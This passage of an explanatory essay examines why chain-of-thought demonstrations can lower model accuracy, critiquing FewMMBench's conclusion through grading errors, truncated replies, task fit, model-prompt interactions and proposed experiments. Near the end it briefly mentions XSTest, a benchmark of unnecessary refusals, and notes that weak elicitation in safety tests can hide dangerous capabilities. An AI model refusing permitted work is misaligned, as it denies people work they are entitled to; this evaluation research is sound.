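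They first tried to improve the demonstrations by replacing the traditional rationales with solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, in prompts for the 7B, 14B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5. These solutions worked better than the traditional rationales but seldom beat a prompt with no demonstrations. The prompted models also failed to adopt more advanced habits such as self-reflection.

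The researchers then damaged all three types of demonstration by replacing half of the text with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word with "XXX". Any annotator would give such rationales the lowest score, but accuracy stayed about the same in most cases, and the 72B model sometimes did slightly better with half of the text replaced.

Demonstrations did help some weaker models, including LLaMA3.2-1B, LLaMA2-7B and the first Qwen-7B. Cheng and colleagues think the demonstrations gave these models intermediate steps they could not easily produce themselves. Size was a poor predictor of which models would benefit. The newer Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without demonstrations, though it is much smaller than LLaMA2-7B.

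Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the content of demonstrations. They also examined attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it writes, and found that Qwen2.5-7B gave little to the demonstrations. But attention maps are weak evidence about what changes an answer, and the damage experiments provide more direct evidence.

Another of their results shows that "ignore" is too strong a word, at least for LLaMA3.1-8B. Adding eight demonstrations changed whether this model's answer was right on 183 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so the model made 183 errors without demonstrations and 182 with them, with only 91 errors on the same questions. Perhaps any change to the prompt would have done the same, but the demonstrations clearly affected what the model wrote.

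All the prompts in this study told the models to reason step by step, so demonstrations could not help by getting the models to write out their reasoning, which had been the main benefit for text-davinci-002. The study also covers only mathematics, where recent models have had a lot of training. The base-9 results suggest that the content of demonstrations could matter far more on an unfamiliar task.

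### Good reasoning that lowers accuracy

Reasoning models, which developers train to produce a long chain of thought before they answer, can do worse when given demonstrations that contain good reasoning. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested five such models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each query, a program chose as demonstrations the most similar problems from about 114,000 with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The paper describes these solutions as high quality because of their source, not because of human ratings.

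Accuracy fell for every model on both tests, and it fell further with each added demonstration. On AIME, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, one demonstration lowered it by 1 to 5 points, and three by 4 to 8. AIME has only 30 problems, so the exact figures are uncertain, but accuracy fell in every case.

*From Harm to Help* gives two explanations. The first is that a model may treat a similar problem as if it were the same one. In one example, the query is about numbers that use the digits 1 to 8 and are divisible by 22. The demonstration uses the same digits to make two four-digit numbers that are as close together as possible, and splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model reuses this split in the query without working out what divisibility by 22 requires.

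The example is weaker than the researchers suggest. If each digit is used once, the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18 for the number to be divisible by 22, so the borrowed step happens to be true. But the model had no valid basis for it and left out the other requirement, that the last digit be even.

The second explanation is that a model may fail to identify which part of a demonstration is useful. One query is about how people can choose from a row of 16 chairs so that nobody has neighbours on both sides. The demonstration solves a different problem by listing every forbidden pair. A good student would adapt this method by listing the forbidden groups of three chairs in a row. The model instead applied a much stricter rule, that no two people could sit next to each other.

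These two explanations come from reading individual responses, so they don't show how much of the drop each one causes. An experiment supports the first explanation. The researchers let the model write its reasoning with the demonstration in the prompt, then removed the demonstration before the model gave its answer. Accuracy was higher than when the demonstration stayed, but still lower than with no demonstration. Some of the harm therefore occurs at the answer stage, after the reasoning.

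Models without this kind of training can benefit from similar material. Yang and colleagues gave ordinary models long rationales from reasoning models as demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of questions that LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly.

| Demonstrations | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Joining last letters of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, hand-written | 77.0 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Long, from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 82.5 | 30.8 | 76.0 |
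| Long, from QwQ-32B | 62.0 | 29.8 | 84.9 |

The rationales from QwQ-32B doubled accuracy on one task and lowered it by 15 points on another. On GSM8K, the model also did much worse with them than with rationales from a smaller reasoning model. Yang and colleagues attribute this to length, and find that the best length depends on the model and the task.

The baseline in this table is short demonstrations rather than none, so the results don't conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that better demonstrations seldom beat none. Yang and colleagues also report that their models imitated the reflective style of long rationales, which does conflict with what Cheng and colleagues report.

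### Training on a rationale and prompting with it

Two of the models in *From Harm to Help* had been trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Like the other models, they did worse when the prompt included reasoning of the same kind. They should have coped well with it if, as one theory holds, reading demonstrations affects a model much like a little more training on them.

Evidence that rationales make good training data is only weak evidence that they make good demonstrations. Training uses many thousands of examples, so it can build a general skill and average out the faults of individual examples. A model prompted with three demonstrations can copy their particular numbers and phrases into its answer. This limits what ratings like those of Liu and colleagues can show about demonstrations, because their annotators scored reasoning chains meant for training.

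The quality of the rationales in its prompt made no difference to Flan-PaLM, but that is no reason to think that training it on bad ones would have been harmless.

### How the prompt uses a demonstration

The same reasoning can help or harm depending on how the model is told to use it. *From Harm to Help* proposes a method called Insight-to-Solve, in which the model first compares the demonstration's question with the query and notes how they differ. It then reads the demonstration's reasoning and extracts any strategy that would carry over. Finally, it solves the query using only those notes, so it cannot copy steps from the demonstration. A longer version also has the model criticise and revise its reasoning.

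On AIME, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 42.0% without demonstrations, 48.0% with this method and 51.3% with the longer version. GPT-4.1 rose from 34.0% to 48.0% with the basic method. Part of the gain may come from the extra computation. The 7B model scored 46.7% when its most common answer from three independent attempts was used, and 52.0% with 32 attempts. Still, good demonstrations that had lowered accuracy in an ordinary prompt did not lower it in a better-designed one.

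Wrong reasoning can help a model if the prompt labels it as wrong. Chia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo four demonstrations, each with a correct explanation and a second one labelled as wrong. A program made the wrong explanations by shuffling the numbers or names in the correct ones. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 69.2% with correct explanations alone to 79.0% with both.

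On three of their seven datasets, correct explanations alone had lowered accuracy:

| Dataset | No explanations | Correct explanations | Correct and wrong explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 69.3 | 67.2 | 81.6 |
| ASDIV (arithmetic) | 75.8 | 70.8 | 84.4 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 59.4 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

Anyone who looked only at the first two columns would be in the same position as Dogan and colleagues, with good demonstrations and a drop in accuracy. They would be wrong to blame the model, because the same model did much better once Chia and colleagues added the wrong explanations. Chia and colleagues don't report why the original prompt did worse, but a different prompt could fix the problem.

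### What this means for high ratings

Dogan and colleagues conclude that the models are at fault. Whether high ratings support that conclusion depends on how much the quality of rationales affects the models.

If the models ignore the rationales, as Cheng and colleagues found for strong models on mathematics, then accuracy would have been about the same with poor ones. High ratings would therefore not help explain the drop in accuracy, because poor rationales could not have caused it. The cause could still be other features of the prompt, such as its length or the number of images, or the models themselves.

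If the models are sensitive to the quality of demonstrations, the faulty ones could do harm even when overall ratings are high. On average, a 4-shot prompt contains 0.7 answers that the annotators did not accept, and an 8-shot prompt contains 1.4.

Scores fell by an average of 5.2 points when the number of demonstrations with rationales rose from four to eight. If the additional 0.7 wrong answers caused the whole drop, each wrong answer would lower the score by about 7.3 points. The 4-shot prompts already contained 0.7 wrong answers on average, so they should have lost about 5.2 points too, but adding rationales to four demonstrations lowered scores by only 0.4 points. Wrong answers could therefore explain the whole drop only if the rationales also brought a benefit of almost 5 points that offset the harm at four demonstrations and did not grow at eight.

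That seems unlikely, so wrong answers probably explain only part of the drop. They could explain more if harm grows faster than the number of bad demonstrations, as Yang and colleagues found between 5 and 40. It is also hard to say how sensitive the models in *FewMMBench* are, because the experiments above used only text and these models answer questions about images. They also have 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, a range in which Cheng and colleagues found that demonstrations helped some models but not others.

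The prompts could also be at fault even if the annotators were right about every demonstration. In *From Harm to Help*, good solutions to similar problems lowered accuracy because models copied from them. The demonstrations in *FewMMBench* resemble the query too, so models could copy from them in the same way.

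## Other reasons accuracy can fall when chain-of-thought is used

Dogan and colleagues blame "model behavior rather than prompt quality" by process of elimination, so their conclusion holds only if nothing else could have lowered the scores. But a grading program can misread correct answers, some tasks do not suit written reasoning, and a prompt that works for one model can fail with another.

### Answers the grader cannot find

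To mark a reply, a program first has to find the answer in it. Cheng and colleagues found that two open-source evaluation toolkits, OpenCompass and Open-Instruct, took the last number in a reply as the answer to a GSM8K question. But the prompt asked models to put the answer inside "\boxed{}", a typesetting command that draws a box. Without demonstrations, models often boxed the answer and then kept writing. In one case the model boxed the right answer, 6, but the program extracted 12 and marked the reply wrong.

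When Cheng and colleagues changed the scoring program to read the number in the box, zero-shot accuracy rose above that of every prompt with demonstrations. This comparison favoured the zero-shot prompt because they had corrected only its scores. After they corrected the scores for both kinds of prompt, demonstrations still brought strong models no real gain.

The old program made demonstrations look useful because each one ended with its answer and models copied this ending, so the last number in the reply was usually the right one to read. Cheng and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of the demonstrations with "xxx". Under the old program, accuracy fell in stages as they removed the questions, then the rationales, then the closing words "So the answer is". Demonstrations with only the closing words left still helped a little, but accuracy returned to the zero-shot level once those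 were removed too.

*FewMMBench* shows signs of a similar problem. With at most four options per question, guessing should get at least 25% right. Without demonstrations, Qwen2-VL-2B scored 18.4% and xGen-MM-Mini-Base 15.8%. Neither model had received instruction tuning (training to follow requests). If the answers that the program could recognise were no worse than guesses, at least 26% of Qwen2-VL-2B's replies (1 − 18.4/25) contained no recognisable answer. Its accuracy rose to 62.2% with four randomly chosen demonstrations. Dogan and colleagues take such gains as evidence that models without instruction tuning benefit most from demonstrations, but part of the benefit must have come from learning what form of answer to give.

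Rationales could have the opposite effect, because a reply that discusses several options before choosing one is harder for a program to read. With four demonstrations that included rationales, the 26 models averaged 67.7%. If eight demonstrations made one more reply in every 13 unreadable, whether or not its answer was right, average accuracy would fall by 5.2 points, which is the whole drop. Dogan and colleagues do not report how many replies their program failed to read. *To CoT or not to CoT?* adapted its answer-reading program to each model and dataset to keep that number low.

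### Replies that stop too soon

Researchers limit the length of replies to save time and money. A model that reasons first may reach the limit before giving an answer, which doesn't happen when it answers in one word. Dogan and colleagues found some replies that repeated themselves until they reached the limit and others that left out the answer, but they do not say how common these were.

InternVL2.5-4B's accuracy collapsed when the number of demonstrations with rationales rose from four to eight. InternVL2.5-4B-MPO, a variant of the same size, fell from 71.0% to 52.4%, while the two 8B versions lost only 6.2 points and 1.0 point. Missing answers could explain InternVL2.5-4B's collapse, but so could worse reasoning, and distinguishing between them would require reading the replies.

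Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, describe a case in which missing answers did lower the score. They gave models long lists of features of four apartments and asked which apartment was best. When the best one was only slightly better than the rest, Llama 3.1 70B scored 42% with a direct answer and 6% when it reasoned first. Random guessing would give 25%. Llama often failed to return an answer after reasoning, so the 6% is a poor measure of how well it can compare apartments. Claude 3 Opus improved from 35% to 50% on the same questions.

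Whether a missing answer counts against the model depends on why it is missing. If the length limit cut off a sound argument, the limit was too low and the test is at fault. If the model was repeating itself, a higher limit would not have helped. The model did fail in that case because it didn't stop, but it may still have reasoned correctly.

### Rounded weights

Dogan and colleagues quantized many of the models, which means they rounded each weight to fit into fewer bits than the usual 16 or 32. They used 8 bits for the InternVL models and 4 bits for Idefics2 and the LLaVA models. Quantization saves memory but slightly changes what the model writes.

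Reduced precision could affect comparisons between models, since some lost more precision than others. It is a less likely cause of the drop in accuracy, because each model presumably ran at the same precision whatever the prompt. Small errors might build up over a longer text, but the scores don't show this. The four Phi and xGen-MM models ran without reduced precision, and their accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points between four and eight demonstrations with rationales, slightly more than the average for all 26 models.

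### Tasks that do not suit written reasoning

*To CoT or not to CoT?* drew on 1,218 comparisons between reasoning and direct answers, and found that chain of thought helps mainly in mathematics and logic. Reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without. The paper's own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions that had an equals sign in either their text or the reply.

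Chain-of-thought can also lower accuracy on tasks that involve images. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 ordinary multimodal models on 12 kinds of task, asking each model either to answer directly or to think first. The table shows the average change in score, in percentage points, for the six tasks with exact figures in the paper.

| Task | Change with written reasoning |
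|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6.1 |
| Comparing several images | +4.9 |
| Science | +2.9 |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3 |
| Locating an object in the image | −4.6 |
| Counting objects | −4.8 |

These prompts contained no demonstrations, so bad demonstrations cannot have caused the losses. *FewMMBench* consists largely of tasks like those at the bottom of the table, such as recognising objects and their attributes. It also includes counting, where adding rationales lowered the scores of two of the better models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and InternVL2.5-8B-MPO, by 2 to 3 points.

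One reason for such losses is that words can leave out what matters in an image. Liu, Geng and colleagues showed six models a face and asked them to find the same person among five candidates. All the faces in a question matched on seven features, including age group, eye colour and type of hair, so a description of one fitted all of them. Every model was less accurate when it reasoned first, though one model's fall was small enough to be chance. GPT-4o dropped from 64.0% to 51.2% and Claude 3 Opus from 44.0% to 29.6%. The models also did worse with reasoning when asked only whether two pictures showed the same person, so the losses were not just due to mixing up the candidates.

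Liu, Geng and colleagues chose this task because people who describe a face in words can become worse at recognising it, which psychologists call "verbal overshadowing". The effect in people is less robust than it once seemed. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a replication found only a fraction of the original effect when people immediately described what they had seen, but nearly all of it with the original timing. Comparing models with people is a good way to find tasks on which models may fail, but it does not show that models and people fail for the same reason.

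Another explanation is that models attend less to the image as they write. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, interrupted three multimodal reasoning models at various points and made them answer immediately. Accuracy first rose with more reasoning, then levelled off or fell. On two tests that depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than 2 points below its peak, which almost cancelled the earlier gain. Of the errors made by one model, Vision-R1, 55% were about what the image showed and 33% were logical. In about a third of the cases with visual errors, the model had answered correctly earlier.

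That last figure probably overstates the harm, because it counted a right answer at any earlier point. A model that guessed at random each time among four options would be right at least once in five guesses 76% of the time. In a more convincing second experiment, Tian and colleagues showed the models the image four more times during their reasoning, and average accuracy was about 1.5 points higher than with ordinary reasoning. The models' weights were the same, so part of the loss came from how the models received the image.

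Longer reasoning also goes with more errors outside perception. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports this for questions about what other people believe or intend. Models often started from the answer options and looked for a justification for one of them. They were less often misled by wrong options when they had to reason before matching their conclusion to the options. *FewMMBench* is also multiple choice, so models tested on it could take the same shortcut.

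The nature of the tasks can explain only part of the drop in accuracy in *FewMMBench*, though. If reasoning about images lowered accuracy by itself, it should have clearly done so with four demonstrations, but rationales made almost no difference on average in that case. The tasks could explain the larger drop with eight demonstrations if the models also wrote longer replies, but Dogan and colleagues do not report whether the replies were longer. To the extent that the tasks caused the drop, the mistake was asking for reasoning at all, and better rationales would not have fixed it.

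### Prompts that suit one model and not another

In another experiment by Liu, Geng and colleagues, models had to decide whether two statements contradicted each other. The first had the form "If A then it is always the case that B". The second was either that A was true and B was not, which contradicts the first, or only that B was not true. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the largest set of sentences, where guessing would give 50%.

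| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.2 | 93.9 | +40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6 | 81.6 | +26.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2 | 67.5 | +2.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 62.7 | 58.8 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.2 | 68.2 | −5.0 |

GPT-4o was the worst of the five with direct answers and the best with reasoning. The request to reason was neither a good prompt nor a bad one in general, because its effect depended on the model. Statisticians call this an interaction. A score can be split into four parts:

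score = overall mean + model effect + prompt effect + interaction

The four scores for GPT-4o and Gemini average 72.1. GPT-4o's scores average 1.4 points above that, and the scores with written reasoning average 8.9 points above it. Adding both differences to the mean gives 82.4 for GPT-4o with reasoning, but it scored 93.9. The remaining 11.4 points (after rounding) are the interaction, which is larger than either other effect. The interaction comes from the combination of model and prompt, so assigning it to one of them would be arbitrary.

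In *FewMMBench*, too, the effect of adding demonstrations with rationales differs greatly between models. When their number rose from four to eight, the instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B gained 0.9 points and InternVL2.5-4B lost 24.1. Dogan and colleagues nevertheless summarise their results by saying that chain-of-thought prompting degrades performance for all the models they tested.

Averaged over all the models, accuracy is 5.2 points lower with the longer prompt. In the formula above, this average difference is a prompt effect. It does not prove that the longer prompt was badly written, because a weakness shared by every model, such as difficulty with many images at once, would also appear as a prompt effect. But the scores give no more reason to blame the models than to blame the prompt.

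### What a model did and what it can do

Dogan and colleagues use the phrase "model behavior", which can mean two things. In the weak sense, it means what the models did with the prompts they received. The scores show this directly, apart from grading errors, but behaviour in this sense doesn't rule out a bad prompt, because it includes how a model responds to one. In the strong sense, it means a limit of the models that would persist with any reasonable prompt. Only the strong sense supports a contrast between model behaviour and prompt quality.

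Dogan and colleagues lean towards the strong sense when they write about key limitations in how current models use demonstrations. But they acknowledge that they did little to vary the wording of the prompts or the order of the demonstrations, and that more tailored prompts might improve the results.

InternVL2.5-4B answered 73.5% of the questions correctly with no demonstrations, but only 46.0% with eight demonstrations and rationales. It therefore missed at least 27.5% of the questions with the longer prompt after getting them right with the simpler one. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but hardly all of them, so an inability to answer the questions can't explain this model's low score. If the model has a limit here, it is in handling the longer prompt or giving a usable answer after reasoning.

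Apparent limits of chain-of-thought reasoning can also disappear with a better prompt. Liu, Geng and colleagues had models learn labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds of guesses and feedback. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. GPT-4o needed 2.9 rounds on average to learn all the labels when it answered directly, and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it kept relying on the feature that worked for most vehicles and stayed at about eight out of ten correct. When the researchers explicitly told models to match licence plates, reasoning did as well as direct answers.

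### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction prominent in 1965. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone applies the distinction to machines and asks when their failures reflect a real difference in capacity and when they are only superficial.

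Performance can overstate or understate ability. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating and one who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. Researchers who study people guard against both mistakes, but those who study language models worry mostly about scores that overstate ability.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) studies the second mistake. It borrows the idea of "task demands" from research on children, who may fail a test of an ability they have because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. The paper compares a more demanding way of testing an ability in language models with a less demanding one.

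In one of their questions, the model has to work out the price of a coat that is $10 cheaper than a chair, when buying both would come to $13. The tempting answer is $3, and the right one is $1.50. The model has to write the answer in the demanding version, while in the easier version the researchers check whether it assigns a higher probability to $1.50 than to $3. They made similar comparisons for number patterns, predicting words and judging grammar. Models did worse on the more demanding versions, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training.

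The models in *FewMMBench* are small, so they may be especially vulnerable to demands unrelated to the task. Eight demonstrations with images and a request for an explanation add such demands to the task of counting objects in a picture. Under Dogan and colleagues' probability ranking, Idefics2-8B scored over 90% on common-sense questions and over 95% on questions about the order of events, but it did much worse when it had to write its answers. Hua and colleagues showed that ranking by probability can also mislead, but a gap this large is a reason not to treat the written answers as the measure of the model's ability.

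Comparing models with people raises the same problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), citing Andrew Lampinen, points out that people in experiments often get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models may have to answer without preparation.

The distinction between competence and performance applies to a model if it reliably gives the right answer under one fair method of testing and not under another. Some philosophers and scientists may object that competence implies knowledge, which only people have, but the distinction doesn't depend on whether models have knowledge.

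A more practical objection is that a model lacks a useful ability if it needs a special prompt to show it. Most users will not try dozens of prompts, so a system that counts objects correctly only when they phrase the request in a certain way is not much use to them. The claim that a model has a hidden ability can also become impossible to disprove, because someone can always say that an untried prompt would have worked. And a prompt can supply part of the solution. Telling a model to match licence plates gives it the best strategy, so success with that prompt is weak evidence that the model could have found the strategy through its own reasoning.

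This objection is especially strong for *FewMMBench*, because Dogan and colleagues built it to test whether models can learn from demonstrations. Reading eight demonstrations would be an unwanted extra demand in a test of counting, but it is part of few-shot learning. A model that scores 27.5 points lower with eight demonstrations than with none handles such prompts badly, and a developer who planned to use them should know that. Still, this result supports only a claim about reliability with one kind of prompt. To claim a limit on few-shot learning, a researcher would have to show that other reasonable sets of demonstrations fail as well.

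Confusing the two claims is most dangerous in safety tests, where researchers check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a weapon. If elicitation (the effort to get a model's best performance) is weak, a capable model can score as low as an incapable one. Unreadable and cut-off replies have the same effect. A researcher who asked GPT-4o only for direct answers in the contradiction experiment would have reported 53.2% accuracy, close to guessing, on a task it could do correctly 93.9% of the time. An ability that takes a hundred attempts to bring out may be useless to an ordinary user, but someone who wants to misuse a model has good reason to make those attempts.

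## Experiments that can separate the prompt from the model

Dogan and colleagues already have answers from 26 models to the queries in *FewMMBench*, so the easiest follow-up experiment needs only new ratings. Others need rewritten demonstrations or many more model answers, and the most demanding involves training the models further.

### Rating whole prompts

Annotators could score all four demonstrations for each of 112 queries with 448 ratings, about as many as the 450 scattered ratings in *FewMMBench*. Researchers could then check whether models lose accuracy mainly on the queries with bad demonstrations.

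The best outcome to measure is how a model's answer changes when researchers add rationales to the same four demonstrations. The change is +1 if the answer goes from wrong to right, −1 if it goes from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. A regression then relates these changes to the number of faulty demonstrations:

Δᵢₘ = *a*ₘ + *b*Fᵢ + *c*Lᵢ + *e*ᵢₘ

Δᵢₘ is the change for query *i* and model *m*. Fᵢ is the number of faulty demonstrations in the prompt, Lᵢ is the prompt's length minus the average length, and *e*ᵢₘ is whatever the other terms do not explain. The slope *b* is the average effect of one more faulty demonstration. The intercept *a*ₘ is the expected change for model *m* when the prompt has average length and no faulty demonstrations.

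If *b* is clearly negative and *a*ₘ is close to zero, faulty demonstrations in the prompt explain the drop in accuracy. If *b* is close to zero and *a*ₘ is clearly negative, accuracy falls even when annotators find no faults in the demonstrations. This suggests that the model is the cause, although a feature that annotators did not rate could still be responsible.

Rationales did little harm with four demonstrations, so it would be more informative to rate prompts with eight. The same budget would cover only 56 of these prompts if every demonstration were different. But demonstrations in the plurality task recur so often that 529 ratings would cover the prompts for all 250 queries. Because these prompts share demonstrations, they would be less informative than 250 separate ones, but they would still provide far more information per rating.

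A study of 112 queries can detect only large effects. If 12% of a model's answers change when rationales are added, and about half the prompts contain a faulty demonstration, the 95% margin of error on the difference between good and bad prompts is about 13 percentage points for one model. With 26 models, it would shrink to 2.5 points if their answers were unrelated. The same queries tend to be hard for different models, so the true margin is between the two. Errors in the ratings also flatten the slope, so a small *b* is weak evidence that faults are harmless.

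Question difficulty is also a confound, and more ratings would not remove it. A model that writes bad rationales for a certain kind of question probably does so because the question is hard, and it may be hard for other models too. Measuring changes in answers instead of accuracy removes part of this bias, but answers to hard queries may also be easier to change. Researchers have to change the rationales themselves to rule this out.

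### Changing the rationales on purpose

In this experiment, each model answers the same queries with five versions of the same demonstrations. The first has no rationales, and the second has the original ones. In the third, experts have corrected the faults in the originals. In the fourth, researchers have added faults like those the annotators found, such as misreading the image. The fifth replaces each rationale with neutral text of the same length.

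The neutral text shows whether length alone does harm. Models tend to copy the format of demonstrations, so they may also write neutral text before they answer, which makes their replies about as long as in the other versions. But neutral text can also do harm, as when irrelevant rationales led one older model to write irrelevant reasoning, so researchers should try at least two kinds of neutral text.

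The table shows two invented sets of results for one model, as percentages of correct answers.

| Version of the demonstrations | Pattern A | Pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 75 | 75 |
| Original rationales | 68 | 68 |
| Corrected rationales | 75 | 68 |
| Damaged rationales | 58 | 67 |
| Neutral text | 74 | 74 |

In pattern A, correcting the rationales eliminates the drop in performance, and damaging them makes it larger. The drop therefore came from faults in the prompt's original rationales, even if their average rating was high.

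In pattern B, rationales lower the model's score by about seven points whether they are good or bad, while neutral text lowers it by almost nothing. Better rationales would not have helped, which is what Dogan and colleagues believe about their models. The model can answer 75% of the questions without rationales, so its weakness is in using them rather than in the task. If the score with neutral text had also been 68%, the likely cause would be the prompt's length, and the obvious remedy would be to shorten it.

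Annotators should rate all the versions, mixed together and without labels. This would confirm that the corrections and the damage worked as intended. It would also provide both human ratings and model accuracy for the same altered rationales, which the earlier damage experiments did not.

In *EffiReason-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) carried out part of this design with text-only questions. GPT-4o drafted the demonstrations, and people checked them for clarity and correctness. The researchers then made noisy copies by deleting, shuffling or repeating steps. They also shifted some numbers slightly in the mathematics problems and reversed connecting words in the others, changing "therefore" to "however" and "because" to "despite". They tested Qwen2.5-7B with one, four, eight and twelve demonstrations.

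Noise in the demonstrations lowered accuracy in most cases, but how much depended on the prompting method. Ordinary chain of thought lost very little accuracy, while two methods that push the model towards very short reasoning lost the most, especially in mathematics. The model was the same throughout, so its sensitivity to bad demonstrations depended partly on the rest of the prompt.

*EffiReason-Bench* has no version with neutral text, so it cannot separate the effect of content from the effect of length. Huang and colleagues also used one fixed list of demonstrations for each combination of dataset and number of demonstrations. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but anything unusual about a list affects every result obtained with it.

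### How small a difference can be detected

When a model answers the same queries with two prompts, only the queries whose result changes affect the difference in accuracy. If *d* is the share that change, *D* is the difference in accuracy, and *n* is the number of queries, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √((*d* − *D*²)/*n*)

For small differences, *D*² is close to zero. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, adding demonstrations changed the result on 14% of questions, so 12% is a reasonable assumption for *d*. The last column in the table below gives the true difference an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting.

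| Queries | 95% margin | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (one task) | 4.3 points | 6.1 points |
| 2,250 (nine tasks) | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |

Dogan and colleagues report 250 queries per task in one place and a total of 3,250 samples in another. With 3,250 samples, the margin would be 1.2 points.

Adding rationales to four demonstrations changed accuracy by less than 1.5 points for 23 of the 26 models, so most of these changes could be due to chance. Two of the better models lost 2 to 3 points in counting, which is also within the margin of error for a single task. The average fall of 5.2 points between four and eight demonstrations is much too large to be due to chance.

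The margin also affects how much work it takes to correct the rationales. If corrections raise accuracy by 2 points, researchers need about 2,350 queries to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. They can save work by using only queries whose prompts contain at least one faulty demonstration, since prompts without faults would stay the same and dilute the effect.

These margins show how the scores might vary with other queries of the same kind, but not with other prompts. Even with a million queries, *FewMMBench* could give a misleading result if the wording of its templates suited some models badly. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks graded by language models, where part of the error in comparing two systems remains however many questions researchers add.

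### Trying many prompts with each model

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested how much a result can depend on the wording of a single instruction. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the instructions for 25 tasks and removed the versions that were wrong or unclear, which left roughly 200 per task. They then tested up to 16 open models on 100 questions with each version. Wording made a statistically significant difference on 21 of the 25 tasks.

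One of the tasks was to write a word without a certain letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. The better word depends on the model, so this is an interaction between model and prompt. Grading may account for part of the difference, since strict matching can exaggerate the effect of wording.

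On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 74% with its best instruction and 17% on average across instructions. The best score counts against any claim that the model cannot do the task, but the average is a better measure of how reliable it is. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend confirming the best prompt's score on new questions, because the highest of many scores is partly luck. If 240 instructions all had a true accuracy of 50% and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 64% on 100 questions.

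#### Which prompts count as equivalent

Prompts in such an experiment must all ask for the same thing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) is a tutorial on generalizability theory, a statistical method for estimating how well a score carries over to other equally acceptable conditions. It treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument, not another version of the same prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also requires versions to have the same answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method.

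Under the stricter rule, a prompt with rationales counts as a different prompt from one without them. Researchers should therefore create pairs of prompts that are identical except for the rationales. The pairs can differ from one another in wording, in the choice and order of demonstrations, and in who wrote the rationales. Each pair gives one estimate of how much the rationales help or harm a model's performance.

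#### Splitting up the variation

Researchers can then split each estimate into parts:

Δₘₚᵣ = δ + *a*ₘ + *b*ₚ + *g*ₘₚ + *e*ₘₚᵣ

Here Δₘₚᵣ is the change in accuracy for model *m*, prompt pair *p* and run *r*. The average change is δ, *a*ₘ is how far a model differs from that average, *b*ₚ is the same difference for a prompt pair, and *g*ₘₚ is the interaction between model and prompt pair. The last term, *e*ₘₚᵣ, is random variation between runs.

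Suppose rationales lower accuracy by 5 points on average. If the change in accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point across prompt pairs, almost every pair shows a loss, which suggests that the model is the cause. If the standard deviation is 5 points, about one pair in six shows no loss. The prompt then matters a great deal, and the researcher should find out what the pairs with no loss have in common.

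The analysis here needs to use *changes* in accuracy. If researchers split up the variation in accuracy itself, a large share for the model shows only that some models are more accurate than others. The same badly designed prompt could still have lowered accuracy for all of them.

An experiment with only one run for each combination of prompt and model cannot distinguish an interaction between them from random variation, which is why *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three. But more runs cannot replace more prompts. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* points out that a particular prompt affects a particular model the same way in every run, so agreement between runs shows only that the result is stable for that combination.

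A full experiment on *FewMMBench* with ten prompt pairs would need 1.17 million answers per run (10 pairs × 2 versions × 26 models × 2,250 queries). That is less than a fifth of the 6.5 million that Mizrahi and colleagues analysed, and much of the experiment requires no human work.

#### What such studies have found

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, tested three models of similar size on five safety-related benchmarks, such as truthfulness and social bias. They varied the prompt template, the number of demonstrations, the scoring method and the randomness of the output. On three of the four benchmarks with written answers, these settings explained at least as much of the variation in scores as the choice of model did. On XSTest, which measures unnecessary refusals, changing the settings could produce all six possible rankings of the three models.

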